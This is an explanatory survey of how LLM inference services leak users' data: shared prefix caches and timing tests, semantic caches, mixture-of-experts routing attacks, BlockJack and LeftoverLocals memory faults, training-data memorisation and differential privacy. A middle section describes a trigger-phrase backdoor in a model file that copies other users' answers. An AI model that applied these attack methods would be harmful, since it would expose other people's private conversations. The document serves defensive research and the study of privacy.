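The researchers ran five open-source relay programs, none of which gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared an account, one customer's requests could hit text cached from the other's in all five programs, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, these cross-customer cache hits occurred in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own provider accounts and in none of the five in which each customer supplied a separate key. The two setups differed in several ways, but the results make a cache shared by all of the provider's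 customers an unlikely explanation for the hits.

The researchers then examined 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter and found at least one crossing between accounts for 12. Eleven of the others gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. The 12 models carried 33.7 per cent of the group's token volume, but the share of traffic actually exposed may be quite different because the researchers used only one pair of accounts and OpenRouter can send requests for the same model by several routes.

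On one relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered an eight-word text that they had not given to the guessing program. Each word came from the same list of four, so there were 65,536 possible texts. The experiment took 258 requests. The same method would need 98,370 requests if each word could be any of 2,048. The researchers found no stable route on which they could extract arbitrary text.

A relay can't always solve the problem by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces in an organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation must make some of them share. OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request. The relay can instead set a different value for each customer in OpenAI's optional cache key. In a test with one relay program, this reduced crossings from three in three trials to none in three. But OpenAI offers the key for routing requests to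 suitable servers, not as a security barrier, so the relay depends on behaviour that OpenAI has not promised to maintain. A second relay further along the route can also overwrite the key and merge the customers again.

### Adding a salt to the hash

An operator who runs the model can keep users apart with a salt, which enters the chain at the first label:

h_0 = H(salt, first block)

Because the labels are chained, a different salt changes every later label. If Ana and Ben have different salts, Ben's request in the example takes 120 milliseconds whether or not Ana has sent the memo. Each user can still reuse text from their own earlier prompts. The server must derive the salt from the login and a secret, because if users could choose their own salts, Ben could copy Ana's.

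*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such separation slows responses, comparing one cache shared by all users with a cache that has a separate section for each user. Separation increased the time to the first token by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent on Llama-2-70B and by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent on the smaller Llama-2-13B. The paper does not test salts, but they should have a similar effect because they also prevent reuse between users.

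Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to retain much of the benefit, since different users are unlikely to send long identical openings. Data from Chu and colleagues suggest the amount retained depends heavily on the service. In one collection of chats, users could reuse 25.5 per cent of the cached material from other people and 7.1 per cent from themselves. In another, the figures were 9.5 and 31.5 per cent. Separate caches lose the most benefit when an application puts the same long instructions before every prompt.

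Addagada proposes leaving the shared instructions unsalted and adding the salt at the first private block, number *k*:

h_k = H(salt, h_(k−1), block *k*)

For 2,000 tokens of shared instructions followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a time of 41.2 milliseconds. The share of the time saved that this design keeps is

(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 0.93

Sun and colleagues tested a similar split by replaying 5,713 requests from real chats, each preceded by an AI agent's published instructions. The split raised the modelled cost of tokens by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, whereas salting everything made them 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive. The operator has to place the boundary correctly, because a user's name or a retrieved document in the unsalted part would be exposed. Other users can still find out that somebody used the shared instructions. That reveals nothing if every customer has them,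 but a company may want to keep its own instructions secret.

### Sharing only harmless text

Three research systems try to decide automatically which text users can share. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, keeps every new block private until a series of detectors has cleared it. The detectors first look for recognisable patterns, such as email addresses, and pass difficult cases to a language model. SafeKV also makes a shared block private again if its reuse pattern looks suspicious.

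In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that excludes from sharing only the tokens that a detector or the user marks as sensitive, and shares the text between those tokens. In one collection of search questions with retrieved passages, users had written 8.8 per cent of the prompt text, and a detector marked 0.2 per cent as sensitive.

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records which user first sent each block, without evaluating the content. It lets another user reuse the block once, then flags it and restricts further reuse, on the grounds that an attacker needs many attempts to reconstruct a prompt.

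| System | Best reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | 2.66 times the throughput of systems that isolate users | A detector may clear private text |
| CachePrune | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing | A detector may miss private words, and the remaining text may hint at them |
| CacheSolidarity | 30 per cent lower latency than with isolated users | The first reuse already reveals that someone sent the text |

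The CachePrune paper reports that an attacker trying to infer the hidden words from the surrounding text recovered 2.2 per cent exactly and 6.4 per cent in meaning. These rates are fairly low, but they cover only words that the detector had found.

The systems also differ in what they treat as private. A detector can recognise a phone number but may miss a confidential memo that contains no names. SafeKV and CachePrune could then share the cached memo between users, and Ben's test would still work.

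### Why hiding the fast answer fails

Gu and colleagues also suggested that the server could reuse the vectors but delay the answer until it would have arrived without the cache. The provider would save computing time and Ben would notice nothing. Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that this isn't enough, because the server still gets to the requests waiting behind his sooner.

In their experiment on an idle server, a cache hit on 1,024 tokens allowed each of 16 waiting requests to finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. If some of those requests are also Ben's, he can detect the hit from them, even if the server perfectly disguises the response to the first one. Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage:

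P(says "cached" | cached) − P(says "cached" | not cached)

The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When other users' traffic took up to half of the server's capacity, a single test on a text of at least 256 tokens had an advantage of at least 0.98. Random delays helped only when they were long. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the delay added to each response had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the cached text and how the attacker arranged the requests.

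Selective sharing did not prevent the test either. Against CacheSolidarity, the first reuse gave the attacker an advantage of about 0.98. CachePrune can share retrieved documents, but the choice of document may reveal what a user asked. In a trial with encyclopaedia articles on an ordinary vLLM server, Sun and Xiao identified which of four passages a user's question had retrieved in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They assumed the attacker knew when the user was asking.

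They also proved that the conflict is unavoidable. Let *k* be the number of other accounts that have sent or hold a text, ε the largest advantage the provider will accept, and *R* the range of possible waiting times. The average time a user gains from the others' copies of the text is then at most

*R* × *k* × ε

If waiting times vary by up to 1,000 milliseconds, five other accounts have the text, and the provider accepts an advantage of 0.01, the user gains at most 50 milliseconds. If the provider accepts no leak, the gain is zero. The bound applies to ordinary accounts that stay within the provider's request limits. It follows from the same idea as noninterference. If nothing Ben observes may depend on Ana's text, his answers can't arrive sooner because of it. The provider could still save some computing by sharing the cache and holding each response until a server without shared hits would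 have sent it, but users wouldn't get faster responses.

The attack checks whether a known text is in the cache and does not reconstruct an unknown one. With four servers, the advantage for a text of 1,024 tokens fell to between 0.60 and 0.71, even when the system sent matching requests to the same server. If only one in 1,000 of the texts an attacker tries is in the cache, the measured error rates guarantee only that at least 14 per cent of positive results are correct. Sun and Xiao nevertheless recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, and the proof supports this recommendation. Sharing cached text between such groups makes responses faster but leaks some information.

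### When the cache passes on content

Unlike a prefix cache, a semantic cache stores finished answers. It reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, so it can return one user's answer directly to another.

Suppose a company's assistant can look up staff records. Ana asks, "How much leave do I have left?", and it replies, "Four days, after your medical leave in March." The cache stores this with a list of numbers representing her question, here (0.8, 0.6). Ben asks, "How many days off have I got left?", which becomes (0.6, 0.8). For lists of length 1 such as these, a common measure of similarity is

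0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

If the threshold is 0.95, Ben gets Ana's answer. He learns about her medical leave and plans his holiday around the wrong number of days, so the reply is both leakage and contamination. A higher threshold would stop this match, but not one where two people ask the question in exactly the same words.

Addagada notes that a salt doesn't help here, because the cache matches similar questions rather than identical labels. The service must limit each search to the current user's entries, as with persistent memory. It could also keep a common cache for questions such as "When is the office closed?", provided that the answers never draw on personal records. Semantic caches can also leak through timing. According to Addagada, an earlier attack called InputSnatch extracted 43 to 100 per cent of its targets from such caches, depending on the area of law the questions covered.

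A newer kind of KV cache can pass on content indirectly. Prefix caching is of little use when the same document appears after different instructions, so some systems store the document's vectors separately and insert them wherever the document appears. The model computed those vectors after reading the text before the document, so they may carry traces of that text into a prompt with a different opening. This doesn't matter in prefix caching, which reuses vectors only when the new prompt has the same opening.

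In October 2026, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi tested in *KV-Repurpose* whether a document's stored vectors can reveal text that came before it, using 100 common American and Japanese family names. They placed each name before a document, asked the model to remember it, and stored only the document's vectors. They then reused those vectors in a prompt that did not contain the name and asked the model to say it. The model gave the correct name in at least one of three attempts for 35 of the 100 names. It never gave the correct name when the vectors were created without a name before the document.

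The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, since both prompts drew attention to the name and each had three chances to appear. But the control makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation. The server also reused exactly the correct vectors, which rules out a fault in the tables that locate cached data. In a real service, the opening could be Ana's conversation and the document a company handbook that Ben opens later.

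Ikeda and colleagues prevent this by computing a document's vectors in a separate request that contains no user's text. The first person to open a document waits while the server processes it, and later users can share the result. This keeps traces of earlier conversations out of the vectors, but a shared document still loads faster once somebody has used it, so the timing side channel remains.

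## Requests computed on the same processor: batches, memory pages and leftover data

Even if a service gives every user a separate cache, the GPU usually computes several users' answers together. To produce a token, it has to read most of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose the weights take up 14 gigabytes and the GPU reads 2,000 gigabytes a second. Each token then takes 7 milliseconds, so a request processed alone gets about 143 tokens a second. If the GPU applies the weights to a batch of 32 requests each time it reads them, it can produce up to about 4,600 tokens a second in total.

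Sharing the weights does not in itself mix the requests. Most steps in the model deal with one token at a time. The exception is attention, the step that draws on earlier tokens, which adds up their value vectors:

output = *a*_1 *v*_1 + *a*_2 *v*_2 + … + *a*_p *v*_p

Each factor *a* depends on how well the current token matches the key vector of the token in question. The sum for Ben's request covers only Ben's tokens, so Ana's vectors never enter it. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that one request therefore can't affect another's computation in a model that uses all its weights for every token. Small rounding differences are an exception.

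### Competing for an expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but some experts may be far more popular than others. Designers can therefore limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the limit as

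capacity = *k* × *C* × *B* × *T* / *n*

rounded to a whole number. Here *B* is the number of requests, *T* the number of tokens in each, *n* the number of experts, *k* the number of experts per token, and *C* a factor that allows some slack.

Suppose Ana and Ben each send two tokens to a model with two experts, each token needs one expert, and *C* is 1. Each expert then accepts 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. Ben's tokens both suit expert 1, but the router places Ana's first:

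| Token | If Ana's tokens suit expert 1 | If Ana's tokens suit expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
| Ana's second | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
| Ben's first | No expert | Expert 1 |
| Ben's second | No expert | Expert 1 |

A token without an expert goes on to the next layer unprocessed, which can make the answer worse. Ben's request is the same in both columns, so any difference in his answer comes from Ana.

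Hayes and colleagues used this effect to make an open model, Mixtral, get 1 + 1 wrong. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit and is not vulnerable, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens. They also assumed that the attacker wrote the other seven requests in the batch, could put the target request last, and saw the model's probabilities for the next token. The attacker changed those seven requests at random until their tokens filled an expert, and the model's most likely answer then changed from 2 to 1. The attack failed when the limit was at least half the batch, or when the requests were in random order.

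Yona and colleagues used the competition to read another user's message. In the version they studied, each expert picks the tokens that suit it best. The attacker fills an expert until it has one place left, and Ana's next token competes with the attacker's guess for it. If the two are identical, they tie, and the one earlier in the batch gets the place. The attacker sends the batch twice, in different orders. If the place goes to a different request each time, the guess is right.

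The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, but only under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. The researchers used just the first two layers of Mixtral, changed its routing, and rounded the router's numbers to produce ties. The attacker had a copy of the model, chose the order of the batch, could include Ana's message in every attempt, and had to consider only 27 characters. The attacker also had to work out which experts had processed a token. Two layers of eight experts allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, but 32 such layers would allow 2²⁵⁶. Yona and colleagues describe the attack as infeasible against real systems at present, and no one is known to have used either attack on real users.

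Removing the capacity limit stops tokens from displacing each other, but the service may waste memory and computation on unevenly loaded experts. Shuffling the batch takes fewer resources, but it makes an attack harder without preventing it. More generally, Yona and colleagues recommend that routing keep different users' data independent.

### A model file that copies other users' answers

An attacker who can alter the model itself can make it copy data between requests in the same batch, without relying on experts or capacity limits. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* by changing the list of operations in a model file. When the attacker's prompt starts with a secret phrase, the altered model can put another user's answer in the attacker's reply, or the attacker's answer in the other user's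 reply. The two functions together added 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the change because they don't contain the phrase.

The copying works whenever the phrase activates it, but it exposes only the answer. To get the question too, the attacker has to make the model repeat it. The researchers did this by altering the weights of one or two layers whenever the phrase appeared. With the best choice of layers, three models with 2 to 8 billion weights repeated the question in 93 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 5 to 8 per cent without the alteration.

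An ordinary user can't carry out this attack, because it requires changing the model before the service loads it. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties that convert open models to other formats and republish them. The attacker also can't choose who else is in the batch, so the method suits eavesdropping on strangers better than spying on a particular person.

Their proposed defence is to check the file before using it, by tracing whose data can reach each output. Every number from Ana's input gets the label (1, 1), every number from Ben's gets (2, 2), and every number from Carla's gets (3, 3). When an operation combines two numbers labelled (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the result gets the label

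(min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*))

Combining two of Ben's numbers keeps the label (2, 2), while combining one of Ben's with one of Carla's gives the label (2, 3). Two different values in a label indicate a mixture, and no later operation can make them equal again. The model's weights have a neutral label, which doesn't change the label of any number they are combined with. The file passes if every number in each user's output has that user's label, such as (2, 2) for Ben. This proves noninterference for the data, but not for response times.

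The researchers ran the check on 1,680 files from a public collection. It proved 361 safe and found leaks between requests in 269. The other 1,050 were undecided, in some cases because the checker lacked a rule for one of the operations. All the leaks came from a memory-saving method that rounds numbers to 256 levels between the smallest and largest value in the whole batch, and none was a planted backdoor. If all the numbers in the batch, including Ben's, run from −1 to 1, the levels are 2/255 ≈ 0.008 apart. If Ana's request contains a 9, the gap grows to 10/255 ≈ 0.039, and the model rounds Ben's numbers more coarsely. Küchler and colleagues consider this difficult to exploit. Choosing the range separately for each request would prevent the leak.

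The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complicated files, and a service needs to run it only once for each version it uses. But a pass is valid only for the input size tested, and a backdoor could be designed to work only at other sizes. The check's validity also depends on the software around the model keeping each user's cached vectors separate.

### BlockJack: a wrong number in the block table

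In November 2026, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, showed what can happen when that last assumption fails. To find token number *p* of Ben's request, counting from 0, vLLM looks up the 16-token block that holds it in its table of each request's blocks:

block = T_Ben[⌊*p* / 16⌋]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For token 20, this is entry 1 in Ben's row. Suppose the entry contains the number 6, or 0110 in binary, and Ana's diagnosis is in block 7, or 0111. If the last bit changes from 0 to 1, Ben's request reads Ana's vectors. Block 7 is a valid block, so the server has no obvious reason to stop.

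Wang and colleagues first simulated the fault by overwriting an entry directly. A single wrong entry exposed another user's information on all seven models they tested. In one example, the attacker asked about flu and received advice on treating Stage 2 lung cancer, which was the victim's illness.

Changing the victim's entry instead causes contamination, in which the model answers the victim using the attacker's text. The researchers tested this with 248 scenarios based on real messages from patients, pairing each with an attacker's milder version of the same complaint. Between 5 and 41 per cent of the answers recommended less urgent care than before but still seemed to fit the patient's question. The rate varied between the models tested and between the five language models that judged the answers. The judges' figures for one small Llama model ranged from 5 to 32 per cent, so the exact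 rate is uncertain, but every judge found such answers from every model tested.

They then caused the fault physically with Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, as well as send ordinary requests. In attempts limited to 90 minutes each, the researchers exposed the victim's information 3 times out of 10 and altered the victim's answer 8 times out of 10.

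Several conditions made the physical test easier than a real attack. The researchers used a desktop computer with memory they knew to be susceptible, and ran vLLM on its main processor instead of a GPU. They paused the model server while attacking the memory, and used privileged software to move the table to a weak spot. Without that software, they succeeded in moving it in 36 of 302 attempts. An attacker may also be unable to predict which block holds whose data on a server that has been busy for a while. The experiment therefore confirms that a physical fault can redirect a request in vLLM, but not that an outsider could do this to a commercial GPU service. There is no known use of BlockJack against real users.

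vLLM's maintainers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026. They and the developers of Sonar, a related program, wrote patches that keep a second record of each request's blocks and compare it with the table before every use. Wang and colleagues found that both patches stopped the faults they tested. The comparison slows the model somewhat, though they don't give a figure. Running a separate server for each customer would also keep a faulty entry from reaching another customer's data, but customers could then no longer share a batch. In the earlier example, a GPU serving only Ana would produce 143 tokens a second instead of 4,600.

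### LeftoverLocals: reading what another program left behind

Data can also leak after a program has finished with it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports that some GPUs did not clear their local memory (small, fast stores inside the GPU) between programs. The next program could therefore read what the last one had left there, even if the two programs belonged to different users.

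On an AMD graphics card, the researchers ran a chat with an open model and, separately, a program that kept copying the leftover data. The input to the model's final layer was about 4 kilobytes, so it fitted in local memory. Because the model's weights were public, the copying program could repeat the final calculation and recover the reply token by token. Some tokens were missing or repeated, and some were replaced by words with similar meanings, but the text was easy to follow. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers had replaced one of the chat program's calculations with a more typical version.

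The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU while the victim is using it, which usually requires no special privileges. Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed this, but could not confirm it. No thefts are known, but this is only weak reassurance because the attack leaves almost no trace.

The researchers found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. The fix is to clear local memory before another program can run. By January 2024, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixes for at least some products. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an optional mode, available from May 2024, that clears data between programs and stops them from running on the GPU at the same time. The mode is off by default, and the more programs would otherwise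 have run together, the more it slows the GPU. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in 2025, reports a similar flaw in the GPU's larger main memory. Newer Linux drivers fix that flaw.

Clearing memory between programs doesn't separate users whose requests run inside the same program, as in vLLM. *Submit #801297*, an April 2026 report in the vulnerability database VulDB, stated that vLLM gives used cache blocks to new requests without clearing them, and that one user's conversation could therefore influence another's answer or even appear in it. The reporter got consistent results in all ten runs.

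Another catalogue, GCVE (2026), lists this flaw as disputed. It quotes a third party who suggests that the answers differed because vLLM had grouped the requests differently, which changes the rounding. It also reports that the proposed patch did not solve the problem. Attention should read only the positions that the current request has already filled, so an uncleared block does not in itself leak data. vLLM has a setting that makes answers independent of the batch. If the differences disappear when a tester turns it on, rounding is the likely cause.

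## Training on user conversations: Lee Luda and later memorisation experiments

In January 2021 the South Korean company Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It had attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Luda's answers contained other people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. These people had submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service, to a Scatter Lab dating-advice app rather than to Luda.

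A leak from a chatbot built on old conversations can expose what someone wrote months earlier in another app, unlike a leak through a shared processor.

### Stored sentences and trained weights

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided the case on 28 April 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a response database. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a legal commentary by Park (2021), explains that Luda answered by choosing one of the stored sentences.

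Suppose Ana once texted a friend, "Send it to 12 Station Road." A stranger later asks Luda where to send a present, and the model picks Ana's sentence as the best reply. The model uses its weights to pick the sentence, but the weights don't have to contain the address. Luda's answers were stored sentences, so the personal details most likely came from the database. The Luda case is a confirmed leak of private messages, but not good evidence that a model had memorised them.

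If Scatter Lab deleted Ana's sentence from the database, Luda could no longer send it, but deleting it from the training data would not change a model that had already learned from it. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported that Scatter Lab said on 15 January it would discard both the database and the model once the official investigations were over.

The Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations. These included keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts, according to Jo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The central problem was consent. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The Commission held that nobody could have expected this phrase to mean that a chatbot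 would use their messages. The friends users had messaged had not even seen the policies.

Some of the people affected also sued. On 12 June 2025 a Seoul court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

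### Measuring what a model has memorised

Current assistants compose new text, so they can repeat a training message only if the weights have preserved it. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text instead of only general patterns. It follows from the way fine-tuning works. For each training text, the program computes a loss,

loss = −Σ log P(token | everything before it)

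and adjusts the weights to reduce it. General knowledge of English helps the model predict most of "You can reach me on 555-0199". It doesn't help with the last four digits, so the model can reduce the loss on them only by linking them to the words around them. Somebody who later types those words may then get the number.

Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure of this effect, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The tester puts a canary into the training data, such as "Noel's code is 2893", where the code is random. After training, the tester computes how probable the model finds each possible code in that sentence and ranks them all. Then

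exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

For a four-digit code there are 10,000 candidates:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.29 − 12.29 = 1.00 |
| 100 | 13.29 − 6.64 = 6.64 |
| 10 | 13.29 − 3.32 = 9.97 |
| 1 | 13.29 − 0 = 13.29 |

Each additional point of exposure halves the code's rank. If the model has learned nothing about the code, every rank is equally likely, and the exposure is below 1 about half the time. With an exposure of 6.64, an attacker who tries the codes in the order the model ranks them finds the right one on the hundredth guess, compared with about the 5,000th on average without the model. Exposure can therefore detect weak memorisation of a code that the model would never write out by itself. Even a code ranked first may not appear in an ordinary answer, because the model may write something other than a code.

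In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used exposure to examine when fine-tuning leads to memorisation. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary paired a question with a customer's name and a four-digit reference code, and the model had to include the code in its answer.

When the question contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after the code had appeared 64 times, because the model had learned to copy the code from the question instead of memorising it. When the researchers blacked out the code in the question but left it in the answer, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

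Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training and on the other training data. In a smaller model trained on each canary eight times, moving the canaries from the start of training to the end raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, equivalent to moving from about rank 1,040 to rank 90. In the bank experiment, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared equally often, but 13.29 when some appeared more often. A company therefore can't test a few canaries and assume that every customer's data is equally safe.

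### Extracting addresses and phone numbers

In extraction experiments, the tester gives a model the text that came before a private detail in its training data and checks whether the model writes the detail. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested this with emails from Enron, an American energy company whose staff emails became public after its collapse. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 14,500 general emails and 2,000 emails containing phone numbers, which they repeated up to five times.

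Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, repeated 800 email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times among 75,000 other examples. Their attacker also knew the preceding text. The table gives the share of details that the models wrote correctly:

| Data | Model | Repetitions | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron phone numbers | Llama-3.2-1B | 1 → 5 | 33.5% → 73.6% |
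| Enron phone numbers | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1 → 5 | 44.8% → 94.4% |
| Addresses and phone numbers | Llama-3.2-1B | 5 → 20 | 16.4% → 94.7% |
| Addresses and phone numbers | Gemma-2-2B | 5 → 10 | 46.9% → 88.1% |
| Addresses and phone numbers | Gemma-3-1B | 20 → 50 | 7.7% → 61.7% |
| Addresses and phone numbers | VaultGemma-1B | 20 → 50 | 6.3% → 45.8% |

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-1B with five repetitions, but one recovered 73.6 per cent and the other recovered 16.4 per cent. The Enron emails are part of a widely used training collection, so the models may have memorised some of the numbers before fine-tuning. The training settings and the texts also differed. Small models can memorise personal details from a few repetitions, but the results don't give a rate that applies to any other service.

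Noor and colleagues trained on their data three times, so a detail with five repetitions appeared 15 times in training. To check whether some details were easier to learn than others, they also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. The share recovered rose from zero with one repetition to 36 per cent with five and 98 per cent with 50.

Repetition matters less when private details appear only in the model's training inputs. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital reports. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often Llama-3.2-1B produced it.

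Given only the preceding text, this model correctly completed one name before fine-tuning and one after. When the attacker also supplied the first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but they covered 15 different names both times. Some apparent memorisation can therefore be a good guess at a common name, so a test needs results from the model before fine-tuning for comparison.

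These findings matter when a company chooses which parts of a chat to train on. If it trains the model to predict only the assistant's replies, Ana's messages serve as context, and a reply that repeats her phone number mainly teaches the model to copy. The risk of memorisation is greater if the reply contains something absent from the rest of the training record, such as a booking code that the assistant looked up. It is also greater if the company trains the model on both sides of the conversation, because the model then has to predict every word Ana typed.

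### Protecting a person instead of a message

Differential privacy limits how much any one part of the training data can change the result. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *D* be all the training data, *D*′ the same data without one part, and *S* any set of possible models, such as those that complete "Ana's code is" correctly. A training method A is differentially private if

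P(A(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(A(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

and if the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions.

The protection depends on what is removed. Most research considers removing a single example, such as one message, as Ganesh and Charles point out in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025). User-level differential privacy considers removing everything one person contributed, so it limits how much that person's combined data can change the model. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) argued that language models need this version because one user may supply thousands of examples.

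Suppose a company protects single messages with ε = 1, and a model trained without Ana's messages would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving her code. If she wrote one message, the chance rises to at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 in 10,000, ignoring δ. If she wrote 300 messages and mentioned the code in all of them, the simplest general rule multiplies ε by 300. The limit on the increase is then

e³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹³⁰

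A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit promises Ana nothing.

To give her ε = 3 for all 300 messages, the company would have to protect each message with ε = 0.01. Even then, if δ was 0.00001 for one message, it would grow to about 0.019 for all of them:

0.00001 × (e³ − 1) / (e^0.01 − 1) ≈ 0.019

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) derived a tighter calculation for the usual training method, but the protection still weakens as a person contributes more.

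In real datasets, some users contribute far more text than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Enron emails in which the median sender had written 2 training emails, the average was 13.2, and one sender had written 5,049. A privacy guarantee that covers single emails protects that sender far less than most others.

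Chua and colleagues describe a method that treats them equally. At each step the program chooses a random group of users and some of each user's messages. It computes the gradient, the change in the weights that would best reduce the loss, and averages it over each user's chosen messages. If a user's average gradient *g* is longer than a limit *C*, the program shortens it:

*g*_new = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖ / *C*)

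With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. The program then averages the users' gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights. Even if Ana has written far more than Ben, she can't push the model further in one step than he can, and the noise hides whether she took part.

The guarantee covers only the messages that the company counts as Ana's. In the Lee Luda case, one person submitted a conversation that two people had written. If the company counts it as the submitter's alone, the other person's secrets may appear in many people's data and get much weaker protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to creating artificial data from private data, therefore distinguishes methods that assign an email only to its sender from those that assign it to several people. It recommends protecting whole users or larger units whenever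 possible.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes that user-level fine-tuning relies on a trusted central trainer with access to users' raw histories. The mathematics therefore protects Ana from people who use the finished model, but not from the company, whose computers still read the original messages.

### What the noise costs

Chua and colleagues measured how much user-level protection worsens a model's predictions. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and now very old model, on up to ten emails per sender. The perplexity was 19.5 without protection, 28.5 with ε = 8 and 35.2 with ε = 1. The effect on a current assistant may be quite different.

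The newer figures from Noor and colleagues are for single-example protection, with ε = 5. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary and protected fine-tuning:

| Model | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% → 83.3% | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% → 74.7% | 74.6% → 58.0% |
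| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% → 47.8% | 54.1% → 32.4% |

The second task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Protecting whole users at the same ε would normally require more noise or fewer messages from each user, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

After protected training, the attack recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts, including 960 on details repeated 50 times. The simple rule would give those repeated details ε = 250, which guarantees nothing, but the noise was still enough to stop this attack. A mathematical guarantee covers the worst case, so without one, a stronger attack might still recover something. Shortening the gradients without adding noise was much less reliable. With 50 repetitions, the attack recovered every detail from Llama, and more from Gemma-3 than after ordinary training.

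Differential privacy also makes rare facts harder to learn, whether or not they are private. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that a fact had to recur several times before a protected model learned it, and that protected models made up more false statements. If only Ana's chats explain how to repair an unusual machine, the protection that hides her secrets may also keep the model from learning the repair.

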